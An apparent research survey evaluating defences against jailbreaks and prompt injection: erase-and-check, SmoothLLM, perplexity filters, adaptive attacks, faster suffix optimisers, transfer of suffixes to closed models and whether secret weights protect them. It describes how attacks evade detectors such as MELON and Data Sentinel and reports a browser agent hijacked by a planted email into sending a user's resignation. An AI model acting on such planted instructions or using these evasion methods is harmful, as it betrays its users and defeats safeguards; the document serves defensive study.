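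SmoothLLM's guarantee depends instead on k or ε, which nobody can measure for a suffix that doesn't exist yet. The argument about overlap doesn't transfer easily either. An attacker who alters an image usually wants the change to be small, whereas a suffix adds 20 or more arbitrary tokens and may be longer than the request. Randomly altered copies of the request with the suffix would look almost nothing like altered copies of the request without it, so an operator could learn very little about one from the votes on the other.

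### Erasing the suffix

A defence can still have a guarantee that assumes nothing about how a suffix works. A suffix attack leaves the harmful request intact at the start of the prompt, so removing the right number of tokens from the end recovers the request exactly. The operator doesn't know the right number but can try them all. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, call this procedure erase-and-check:

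1. A safety filter, which is a model that labels text as harmful or safe, checks the whole prompt.
2. The software erases the last token and the filter checks the remainder, then the last two tokens, and so on up to a maximum of d.
3. If the filter labels any of these texts harmful, the software rejects the prompt.

If the suffix has at most d tokens, one of the remainders is the original request. A filter that recognises the clean request as harmful will therefore reject the attacked prompt too, whatever the suffix contains. Averaged over a set of harmful requests, this gives the certificate:

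share of attacked requests caught ≥ share of clean requests caught by the filter

An operator can find the certified rate by running the filter on clean harmful requests, without generating any attacks. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters on requests from AdvBench. Llama-2, prompted to act as a classifier, caught 92%. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, caught all 120 requests held out from its training.

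The researchers adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter with full access to its gradients. Without erasing, 12 adversarial tokens reduced the filter's detection rate from 100% to zero. With erasing, the certificate guarantees that the rate on the same requests stays at 100% for any suffix of up to d tokens, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. SmoothLLM's certificates give no comparable guarantee.

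But the guarantee still depends on the filter recognising the request as the attacker words it. AdvBench requests are blunt, and the filter that caught all those it was tested on had been trained on 400 others from the same collection. If an attacker rewords the request or hides it in a role-play, erasing the suffix leaves that altered version, and the certified detection rate is only as high as the filter's detection rate on such prompts. Kumar and colleagues mention attacks that change the request itself as a subject for future work.

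The proof also assumes that the suffix consists of whole extra tokens. If its first letters merge with the last word of the request into a single token, erasing tokens will never leave exactly the original request. One of the remainders would normally be very close to it, so the filter would probably still catch the attack, but the proof wouldn't cover that case.

### What erasing costs

For suffixes, the number of checks grows linearly with the maximum suffix length, and a limit of 20 tokens requires 21 checks. Kumar and colleagues also extend the guarantee to attackers who insert one block of tokens anywhere in the prompt or scatter tokens throughout it. The software then has to try every possible block or combination of tokens. The table gives the number of checks for a 40-token attacked prompt.

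| Where the attacker adds tokens | Up to 6 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 226 | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | 4.6 million | 620 billion |

In Kumar and colleagues' tests with DistilBERT, checking for a block of up to 20 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt, but checking for up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds. Robey and colleagues call the method intractable for most jailbreaks because the computation it needs grows with the length of the prompt. That objection is fair for scattered tokens, but the method is practical against suffixes because the number of checks depends only on d, the maximum suffix length. Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that scatters its tokens, so an operator might reasonably skip that check.

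More checks also mean more false alarms, because one mistaken "harmful" label is enough to reject a prompt. Cutting a sentence short can change its meaning. In an invented example, "How do I kill a process in Linux?" becomes "How do I kill a" after a few erasures. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of texts and its mistakes were independent, it would reject about 2% of safe prompts after 21 checks and 46% after 611.

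In practice, the mistakes often overlap because the shortened versions of a prompt are so similar. On safe prompts written by ChatGPT, erase-and-check passed more than 97% with Llama-2 and more than 98% with DistilBERT, for suffix limits of up to 30 tokens. DistilBERT did equally well when erase-and-check removed blocks from anywhere in the prompt, probably because its training had included shortened versions of safe prompts. Llama-2 had no such training, and its accuracy had dropped noticeably by the time the blocks reached 12 tokens.

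Real users might see more false alarms than this. DistilBERT's 98.3% on blocks means it wrongly rejected two of 120 prompts, too few to estimate the rate precisely. Users also send code, quotations and long documents, which may contain passages that look harmful once the software removes the text around them. The certificate doesn't limit false alarms, since it covers only harmful prompts that the filter might pass.

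Kumar and colleagues also propose faster versions that give up the certificate. One checks a random 30% of the remainders and caught more than 90% of GCG attacks on the filter, taking about 0.03 seconds per prompt. With 20-token suffixes and an erasure limit of 20, only one remainder is the original request, and a random 30% would include it 30% of the time. Most of the detections must therefore have come from remainders that still contained part of the suffix, which no longer worked with some of its tokens missing. Like SmoothLLM, this version depends on suffixes being fragile, and an attacker could try to build one that still fools the filter after losing some tokens.

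## How the defences fare against attackers who know them

Most of the success rates so far come from attack strings that researchers computed on an undefended model and then tried on a defended one. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), who introduced *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark for attacks and defences, warn that such a test gives only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. If stored strings get past a defence 1% of the time, an attacker who knows the defence can succeed at least 1% of the time, and perhaps nearly always. Researchers did not select the stored strings to get past that defence, so their failure shows little about how well it would stop strings chosen for that purpose.

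Some of the adaptive attacks in earlier sections beat the defence they targeted. When an adaptive attack failed, it was usually the only one tried, so the failure could mean either that the defence was strong or that the attack was weak. Researchers working on image classifiers also had difficulty telling these apart, and for years they mistook weak attacks for strong defences.

### What happened with images

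Researchers tried to protect image classifiers by detecting altered images, cleaning every image before classification, and training the classifier on altered images. Of these defences, cleaning is the most similar to paraphrasing and smoothing. According to Jain and colleagues, cleaning filters often stalled the optimiser that searched for attacks, so they looked strong when their inventors tested them.

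Suppose a filter rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and gives the optimiser no direction to follow. Images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can look for them by leaving the rounding out of the gradient calculation and putting it back when testing the result. Researchers call this kind of false security gradient obfuscation. Attackers with full knowledge of the filters generally overcame them by changing the optimisation procedure in similar ways. Jain and colleagues knew of one cleaning defence, from 2022, that nobody had yet broken, but later analyses suggested that it may merely have required too much computation to attack.

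SmoothLLM is said to be safe from GCG because its random sampling and voting leave no useful gradient. The early claims for these filters were very similar. The argument may still hold for text, but the record with images is a good reason to test SmoothLLM against a determined attack before accepting it.

Training on attacks held up best. Each attack took only one to five gradient computations to generate, so developers could make new ones at every training step. But the training usually made classifiers less accurate and protected them only against a narrow class of attacks.

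### Why text looked different in 2023

Jain and colleagues hoped that language models would be easier to defend than image models, mainly because attacking them takes much more computation. They proposed describing an attacker by how many model evaluations the attacker can run. Attacks on images are usually measured by how much they change the input, but that makes less sense for prompts, since no person checks them for tampering.

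By this standard, a defence would be useful if it made GCG take ten times as many evaluations to find a suffix, or 2.56 million instead of about 256,000. Jain and colleagues also asked whether anyone could prove a minimum amount of computation needed to attack a given defence. Such a proof would give a different kind of guarantee from the certificates for smoothing.

Slow attacks also make defence harder, however. When a single suffix takes hours to compute, a developer can't produce new ones at every training step, which rules out the form of adversarial training that worked best for images. Jain and colleagues instead mixed attack prompts written by people into the fine-tuning of Alpaca. GCG then succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 96% against the ordinary version of the model.

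Their hope therefore depended on text optimisers staying weak. They acknowledged that much stronger optimisers would make language models about as hard to defend as image classifiers.

### Twelve defences against stronger attacks

Two years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences aim to stop jailbreaks, and others aim to stop hidden instructions from hijacking an agent. For each defence, they picked the attacks they thought most likely to work from four families: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, search, and human red-teaming, in which people try to break the system by hand. They gave the attacks plenty of computation to find out whether a defence could be beaten at all.

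In their original evaluations, most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Nasr and colleagues add that defences with near-zero rates on public test sets are often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

Of the 12 defences, three relied on the wording of the prompt, three on training the model against known attacks, four on a separate model that detects attacks, and two on information hidden from the attacker. None was a perplexity filter, paraphraser, retokenizer or smoothing defence. The study is strong evidence that published success rates tend to be too optimistic, but it doesn't measure how far this is true of the defences in the earlier sections.

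The closest of the 12 to smoothing is probably MELON, which protects agents by also running the model on an altered input and comparing the results. After the normal run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one and runs the agent again. If the agent takes any of the same actions, MELON attributes them to an instruction hidden in the material the agent read. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without being given details of how MELON works and 95% of the time with full details. Knowing the design helped, but the attack could keep trying and learn from its failures, which was enough to succeed in most cases without that knowledge. PAIR similarly became more effective when its prompts were refined against a system with a paraphraser in place.

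RPO, which adds an optimised passage of text to the prompt to discourage harmful answers, is the only one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked with GCG. GCG succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. They nevertheless call current gradient-based attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Their GCG result does little to support this. The recommendation seems to rest more on GCG's slowness, the amount of tuning that gradient-based attacks need and the better record of skilled human attackers.

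Jain and colleagues may have been right that text optimisers are weak, but that weakness protects models less than they hoped, because attackers can use other methods. The reinforcement-learning attack ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case, or 160 attempts, whereas a standard GCG run needs about 256,000 evaluations. These counts aren't equivalent, because each attempt goes to the defended system itself and the attacking model also has to be trained. Still, a defence that only increases the computation needed for gradient search does nothing to stop this kind of attack.

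Human attackers did even better than the search attack. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges, and together they beat all 40. On a subset that the researchers also gave to the search attack, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants together 100%. The scoring is harsh, because a defence fails a challenge if any one of hundreds of people beats it. However, a public service faces something similar, because a person who finds a working prompt can share it.

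The scoring is more reliable than in many jailbreak studies. In the competition, the software could check directly whether the agent had carried out the attacker's task, and the researchers also verified successful attacks by hand. They warn that success rates may not be comparable between defences, since each had its own test set. Some defences did better than others, and one detector, PIGuard, held the search attack to a 71% success rate. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

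They give less credit than Jain and colleagues to defences that only make attacks more expensive. In their view, a defence does not provide real security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. The added expense does deter someone who wants a single harmful answer and has little money or patience, but it matters much less if one well-funded attacker can find a string that thousands of others then copy.

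### Tests of filters, paraphrasers and smoothing

JailbreakBench, from 2024, was an early attempt to compare defences under the same conditions. It pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, so that researchers can see whether a defence refuses harmless requests too. It also includes stored attack prompts and working versions of five defences, including SmoothLLM and a perplexity filter.

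JailbreakBench is not fully independent of SmoothLLM. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), Alexander Robey, the first author of *SmoothLLM*, was one of the benchmark's four lead authors and contributed particularly to its code for defences. A bigger limitation is that Robey and colleagues used the benchmark's stored prompts when they tested SmoothLLM on JailbreakBench's requests. They found that GCG succeeded at most 3% of the time on any of four models, but by the benchmark's own standard these rates are lower bounds.

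Chao and colleagues also compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 examples. The refusal-phrase rule agreed with the experts only 56% of the time and wrongly counted 64.2% of the harmless responses as jailbreaks. The best judge, Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt, agreed 90.7% of the time. Older results that rely on the phrase rule may therefore be a poor measure of how many answers were harmful.

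More recent tests show a clear difference between the old suffixes and newer attacks. Xiu and colleagues ran five gradient-based attacks on Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4o rating the answers. I-GCG and AdvPrefix are modified forms of GCG, while COLD-Attack favours fluent text. The last is their own attack, which searches for short, meaningful suffixes.

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
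|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 42% | 0% | 2% |
| I-GCG | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| AdvPrefix | 25% | 0% | 3% |
| COLD-Attack | 35% | 26% | 1% |
| Xiu and colleagues' attack | 100% | 87% | 99% |

The researchers adapted only their own attack to the defences, and only partly. The attack repeatedly samples answers from the target to decide what to aim for. In this test it sampled them from the defended system, but its gradients didn't take the defence into account. Because the other attacks weren't adapted, the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the adaptation and how much from a better attack.

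This test used a strict perplexity filter that checked windows of only three tokens. The filter had little to detect because the new suffixes average about three tokens and read naturally.

The 99% success rate against SmoothLLM again counts an attack as successful if it worked in any one of up to 30 rounds. If each round had an independent 14% chance of success, the attack would succeed about 99% of the time. The defence could therefore be stopping six out of seven attempts and still almost always fail against an attacker who can try 30 times.

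Xiu and colleagues attribute the result to short phrases surviving in most of SmoothLLM's altered copies. With 10% of the characters changed, a 12-character phrase would come through intact only about 28% of the time, so the model must often be able to read the phrase despite the errors, just as it can read a misspelt role-play.

Readable attacks can defeat these defences without adaptation. Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, used a diffusion language model to fill blanks in a role-play template. They prepared the prompts entirely on other models before sending them to the targets. They tested five prompts for each of 100 harmful requests and counted a request as a success if any of its prompts worked. The judge was Qwen3Guard-4B, a model trained to recognise unsafe content.

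| Target model | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 86% | 85% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 88% | 84% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 96% | 97% | 92% |

A perplexity filter can only block prompts, so it can't have caused the rise from 84% to 88% on Gemini. The rise must come from random variation in the answers or the judging. Most of the other differences in the table are just as small.

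The rise from 86% to 95% with SmoothLLM on Llama-3 may be too large to be chance. If a prompt works on most of the altered copies, SmoothLLM's vote discards the occasional refusal and returns one of the harmful answers. The retokenization experiments suggest that character changes can also weaken refusals slightly.

Dumitrescu and colleagues also tried a defence that retrains the layers most responsible for refusals. It lowered the attack's success rate to 69% on Llama-3 and 84% on Gemma. This is still poor protection, but it was better than the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM on both models. The filter detects, and SmoothLLM disrupts, features that fluent role-plays don't have, whereas retraining changes how the model responds to the request.

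### Whether the optimisers have improved

Text optimisers have become faster since 2023. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) introduced Soft-GCG, in which each position in the suffix starts as a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. Because the weights can change by tiny amounts, ordinary gradient descent can adjust them, which avoids testing hundreds of token swaps at every step. The algorithm gradually pushes each mixture towards a single token, then keeps the token with the most weight.

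Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes, about 33 times faster than GCG, which took 81 minutes on the same hardware. A defence that made GCG ten times slower would raise its running time to 13.5 hours. If it slowed Soft-GCG by the same factor, that attack would take 25 minutes. The defence might slow Soft-GCG by more or less than that, but slowing an attack by a fixed factor offers less protection when the attack is already fast.

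Soft-GCG also matched or beat GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only by the refusal-phrase rule, so the result may mean little. In another experiment in the same paper, GCG scored 76% on that model by the phrase rule after a short search, but zero with both of the model judges used. Plain harmful requests with no suffix scored 39% by the phrase rule and zero with both judges. The researchers didn't use a model judge for Soft-GCG, so it is unclear how many of its apparent successes were useful to an attacker.

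Soft-GCG was much less successful on larger models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, its success rate was 58% with one billion parameters, 34% with four billion and zero with 12 billion. It scored 100% on the smallest model, which has under one billion parameters, but that model had stopped producing coherent text. Cakar and colleagues point out that Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens makes the search harder. That could explain low success across the family, but not why the rate falls with size, because all the models share this vocabulary.

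The 12-billion-parameter model may have needed a longer search. The Gemma runs lasted 500 steps, while Cakar and colleagues found that 2,000 steps gave more consistent results in their other experiments. They describe the model as resistant at the limited computation available to them.

Xiu and colleagues ran their attack without such a limit on 40 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, and reported a 100% success rate on every one. This rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the attack continued until it succeeded and the scoring was lenient. The number of rounds it needed is more useful. In each round, the attack took up to ten optimisation steps and sampled answers from the target.

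| Model | Average rounds | Most rounds for one request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.0 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.6 | 276 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 6 |
| Gemma-7B | 55.4 | 250 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.0 | 402 |

Larger Qwen2.5 models took more work to break, in line with the results on Gemma 3, but size explains only part of the difference between models. Gemma-7B took about 35 times as many rounds to break as Llama-3.1-8B, although the two are similar in size. A version of Xiaomi's MiMo-7B with extra reinforcement learning took 16.9 rounds on average, compared with 5.3 for the base model. Good training therefore appears to make attacks take considerably more work, as Jain and colleagues wanted defences to do, but an attacker with unlimited attempts could still break all of these models.

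Other methods use fewer model evaluations. Dumitrescu and colleagues cite 32,000 evaluations per successful prompt for Faster-GCG, an eighth of the number for standard GCG. Their own method uses 38,400 and never computes gradients with respect to the prompt. In their tests it worked about as well with 9,600.

Choosing real tokens is still difficult, however. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a harmless test in which researchers searched for suffixes that make a model answer in German. When they optimised 20 freely adjustable embeddings instead of 20 real tokens, the suffixes worked on 97% of 30 prompts with Gemma-2-2B and 93% with Qwen3-1.7B. Suffixes made of real tokens worked less often, which the researchers attribute to the search over tokens. Better search algorithms may close some of this gap, but some working embeddings may have no equivalent in real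 tokens.

Faster optimisers could help developers as well as attackers, because they reduce the computation needed to train a model on newly computed suffixes. Nasr and colleagues argue that, for images, only this kind of training gave meaningful robustness, and only against the types of attack used in training. Even Soft-GCG is slow for this purpose. Its longer runs take 2,000 gradient steps to produce one suffix, at least 400 times as many as developers needed to produce an attack on an image classifier.

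## The argument that secret weights make white-box attacks irrelevant

Even the fastest optimiser is useless to an attacker who has no weights to run it on. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models secret and offer the models only through an API. Such a company could argue as follows:

1. Gradient-based attacks need the model's weights.
2. The weights of the deployed model are secret.
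3. Suffixes computed on other models rarely work on the deployed model.
4. What the API returns can't replace gradients at a cost that an attacker would accept.

Therefore, gradient-based attacks don't threaten a model that outsiders can reach only through an API.

The third and fourth premises are empirical, and the next two sections examine the evidence for them. The first two premises and the conclusion also have problems.

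Premise 1 is true, but it rules out only one way of producing a suffix for a secret model. GCG needs weights to compute a suffix, but anyone with a text box can use the result, so one person with the right hardware can post a universal suffix for everyone else. Some searches, such as GCD, also don't use gradients. The argument relies on premises 3 and 4 to rule out these other methods.

### Settling for grey-box robustness

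Jain and colleagues take the milder position that robustness against white-box attackers is too much to require in many situations, and they treat it as an aspiration. Their practical goal is robustness against grey-box attackers, who lack the weights. They chose it because OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's parameters secret.

Jain and colleagues also draw on research on images, where about a decade of work had not achieved perfect robustness against white-box attackers. Researchers paid much less attention to defences that rely on secrecy, although companies use them widely. Jain and colleagues give the examples of Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID, which owe much of their security to secret model parameters.

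These examples show that companies rely on secrecy, but Jain and colleagues give no figures for how well either system resists attack. Face ID also stops accepting faces after a few failed attempts, while a chat service may let a customer send thousands of prompts. Keeping detectors of adversarial images secret also failed to protect them.

Grey-box robustness is a goal for defences, not a reason to ignore gradient-based attacks. Jain and colleagues write that attackers can compute suffixes on open models and easily transfer them to models such as ChatGPT. They leave open whether an adaptive attack that beats a defence on a surrogate model would also beat it on the real target.

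### What fine-tuning can't do for an attacker

Another reason Jain and colleagues give for setting white-box attacks aside is that anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune its refusals away and then doesn't need a suffix. They add that many open models were never trained to refuse. That was a fair description in 2023 but is less so now that Meta, Google and OpenAI have all released open-weight models trained to refuse.

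The point about fine-tuning is correct for an attacker who wants harmful text and can get it from their own copy of the model, but not for one who wants to change how someone else's copy behaves. The introduction to the same paper gives examples of the second kind, including a customer-service chatbot that an attacker could manipulate into giving a refund or revealing protected information. An attacker who downloads the chatbot's model and fine-tunes it gets a compliant chatbot with no access to the company's accounts. To get the refund, the attacker has to influence the company's copy, and they control only its input. The downloaded weights help them work out what that input should be.

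An attacker who wants harmful text can use a small open-weight model that never refuses, but that model can't supply knowledge that only a stronger closed model has. To get that knowledge, the attacker must prompt the closed model. The attacker doesn't have its weights, so the danger from gradient-based attacks depends on whether suffixes found on other models transfer to it.

### Which deployed models have secret weights

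An API hides the weights of the copy it serves, but the same weights may be on a public website. So whether premise 2 is true depends on where the model came from.

The argument is strongest for a model whose developer trained it and has never released the weights. Anthropic reports more than 100 security controls around its weights and explains that a thief could use the models without the protections that apply to customers. The controls mainly target sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state, so they don't guarantee that the weights will stay secret from everyone. A thief could fine-tune the stolen model and would hardly need suffixes to get harmful text from it. But the thief could also use the weights to compute attacks on every product that businesses have built on the same model, and the developer couldn't take the weights back.

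For an open-weight model that a company hosts behind its own API, premise 2 is false. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi are all available for download. An attacker can run GCG on the downloaded copy and send the resulting suffix to the hosted one. The host may still have secrets, such as a filter on inputs and outputs or hidden instructions placed before the user's text. These make the attack harder, because a suffix that works on the bare model may fail when the surrounding text changes or a filter blocks it. If the filter is a public model, such as Llama-Guard-3, the attacker can download that too.

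A proprietary filter gives more protection, but perhaps not much more. Nasr and colleagues tested Model Armor, a commercial Google detector whose internals are not public, in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their search attack succeeded more than 90% of the time without gradients. However, it received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a careful host would not reveal. The result is therefore better evidence about whether keeping weights secret helps than about how well a filter works when it gives attackers no feedback.

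### Private versions of public models

Many companies fine-tune an open-weight model on their own data and keep the new weights secret. Premise 2 is then literally true, since no outsider has the exact weights, but an attacker can download the original model. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much that helps the attacker.

The researchers started from eight open-weight chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on five public datasets, which covered general instructions, programming and school mathematics. They then attacked the fine-tuned models with 100 AdvBench requests. GCG had the fine-tuned weights in one condition and only the public weights in another, where the attacker could not query the fine-tuned model while preparing the attack. The table gives average success rates, including those of an attack the researchers designed to find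 prompts that still work after fine-tuning.

| Public model | GCG, fine-tuned weights | GCG, public weights only | New attack, public weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 67.2% |
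| Baichuan2-7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 85.6% |

Keeping the fine-tuned weights private cut GCG's success by about 45% to 70%, but didn't come close to stopping the attack. The new attack did better on every model with only the public weights than GCG did with the private ones. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access to the weights, because the new attack also uses a different search and can start from handwritten suffixes.

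The test may understate the danger in two ways. Tan and colleagues counted a prompt as a success only if it worked on both the public and the fine-tuned model, so they left out any that worked on the fine-tuned model alone. A real customer could also query the model with several suffixes and keep the ones that work. On the other hand, the models tested are small and mostly old, and a company that added its own safety training might move its model further from the public one than these experiments did.

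A company can try to hide which public model it fine-tuned. This should help somewhat, because suffixes computed on an unrelated model transferred much less well in the same experiments. But there are few enough popular open-weight models that an attacker can try suffixes from each. Tan and colleagues also report a defence that reduces the transfer of their own attack and keeps the fine-tuned model useful, which may be better than relying on secrecy.

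### Text that a stranger plants

The attacker can be someone other than the user. Agents read emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and web pages, and a stranger can plant instructions in any of them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test on the company's browser agent. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

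Fine-tuning a private copy of the model would be pointless for an attacker who wants to control an agent logged in to somebody else's accounts. This is the clearest case in which a person with the weights still needs an adversarial input. The victim may never look at the planted text, so the string can be gibberish as long as no filter catches it.

But planting text doesn't reveal any weights. If the agent runs on a closed model, premise 2 is as true as before, and the attacker has to test strings on their own account with the same product. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, the attacker can compute the string directly, as Zhan and colleagues did against agents behind a paraphraser.

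### Whether a defence should survive disclosure

Even if a company's weights are secret and no related model useful to an attacker is public, there is an old argument in security against relying on this. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should remain secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. People can steal equipment, bribe staff or work out a design by studying it, and replacing a design is much harder than changing a key. Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs when they assume that an attacker knows how a defence works.

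A company could reply that its weights are the key, the one secret Kerckhoffs allowed, but they would make a poor key. A good key is short, random, unrelated to anyone else's key and easy to replace. Replacing a large model's weights means training another model. Developers also train on similar text with similar methods, so an attacker may learn something about how to attack one model from the weights of another. When a company fine-tunes a public model, attackers can already get the original weights, which are close to the secret ones.

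SmoothLLM's random alterations are closer to a real key, because an attacker who has read all of the code still can't predict them. But an attack can succeed without learning the secret. Data Sentinel, one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, instructs a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text that an application has retrieved. If the model fails to repeat the key, the defence takes this as a sign that the text contains a planted instruction. The reinforcement-learning attack found text that redefined the application's task but still let the model repeat the key. It evaded the defence in every case, and the model carried out the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

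Researchers continue to propose defences that depend on the attacker not knowing the design. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a layer that rewrites each prompt according to a rule before the model reads it. The paper distinguishes attackers who don't know there is a defence, attackers who know there is one but not its rule, and attackers who know the rule. It tests only the first group and explicitly doesn't claim robustness against the third. Kerckhoffs's principle implies testing against the third group first, unless an operator could replace the rule as easily as a key.

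One can reasonably object to holding language models to the standard of ciphers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that cryptographers can formally prove some algorithms secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. If only provably secure designs were acceptable, operators would have almost nothing to deploy. Erase-and-check is only a partial exception, because its guarantee depends on the safety filter recognising the request as harmful.

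But the lack of proofs is also a reason to be cautious about secrecy. If nobody can prove that a defence withstands an informed attacker, an operator has to test it against one to know how much of its apparent strength would remain after a leak. In Nasr and colleagues' results for MELON, secrecy stopped only about one in five of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which gives a rough idea of how much it can help.

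### White-box tests as a worst-case estimate

A developer always has white-box access to its own models, so it can run gradient-based attacks that outsiders cannot. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, because they use only the interfaces that ordinary users have, and says the main purpose of white-box analysis is to test a system against worst-case attackers and judge its defences. NIST is writing about predictive systems such as classifiers, but the reasoning applies equally well to language models, because someone with the weights can do everything that someone without them can. If the best white-box attack fails, every black-box attack of the same kind must fail too.

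Nobody knows the best white-box attack. GCG is only one algorithm, and gradient-based search over text is still unreliable. In the fine-tuning experiments by Tan and colleagues, an attack that did not use the target's weights beat GCG, which did, on all eight models, so GCG's success rate was a poor estimate of the worst case. A high success rate in a white-box test is a useful warning to a developer, but a low one is not reassuring if GCG was the only attack tried.

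OpenAI has publicly described white-box access as an advantage over attackers. In the post on its browser agent, it says it aims in the long term to combine this access with its knowledge of its own defences and its computing power to find attacks before outsiders do. But the automated attacker that the post describes in detail doesn't use gradients. It is a language model, trained by reinforcement learning, that generates an instruction to plant, receives a simulated agent's response and tries again. Its advantage over outsiders is access to the agent's written-out reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users. It found strategies that had not come up in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports, and OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it found.

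Government testers have received similar help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) early versions of its jailbreak classifiers, the classifiers' scores, details of how the safeguards work, and models with anything from no protection to the full set. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. Anthropic concluded that deeper access made the testing more effective, and it restructured its safeguards after the testers found one of the jailbreaks.

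As far as Anthropic's account shows, this help did not include weights or gradients. The account supports giving testers detailed knowledge of the defence, which Nasr and colleagues also recommend to companies that hire human red-teamers. The case for gradient-based testing is weaker, because neither company has published results showing that it found serious flaws that other methods missed.

### The risk of defending against the wrong attacker

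For a closed chat service, it would be odd to put GCG ahead of attacks that anyone can carry out, because time spent on an attack that nobody can carry out is taken from the others. Many of the weaknesses that government testers found in Anthropic's classifiers required ingenuity and persistence rather than gradients. The testers got harmful requests through by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the text, by writing in cipher and by splitting harmful strings into harmless-looking pieces. A customer could try any of these through an ordinary account.

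Privileged access can also exaggerate a danger. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that AISI's testers could read its safety monitors' reasoning and work without the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers would have neither advantage, and OpenAI says some of the failures would have been much harder to find without those advantages. A developer could spend months repairing such flaws while a simpler one went unfixed.

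This is a good argument about priorities, but it doesn't make white-box attacks irrelevant. Developers can largely automate gradient search, so it need not take skilled testers many hours. White-box tests are most valuable for open-weight models, since every attacker can run the same tests, and for agents, where a single successful attack can do a lot of damage. They are least urgent for a closed chatbot that can only produce text, provided that suffixes found on other models fail on it.

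Developers can also misjudge which attacks are out of reach. OpenAI's account describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and uses software on a person's behalf. CAISI's experts first thought the product's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent through planted text, and the chain worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning of them.

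## Whether suffixes carry over from open models to closed ones

In 2023, many suffixes computed on open models also worked on closed ones. The argument for ignoring gradient-based attacks on closed models depends on such transfer being rare.

### The first results on closed models

Zou and colleagues added the losses of several open models to find suffixes that would work on unfamiliar ones. They computed two suffixes on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco. They then tested the suffixes on five closed models with 388 new harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rates.

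| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request and "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
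| Any of these four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

A single suffix worked much better on most of these models than asking for an answer that starts with "Sure, here's". Joining several suffixes together helped on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, which more often failed to parse the long string and responded with a request for clarification.

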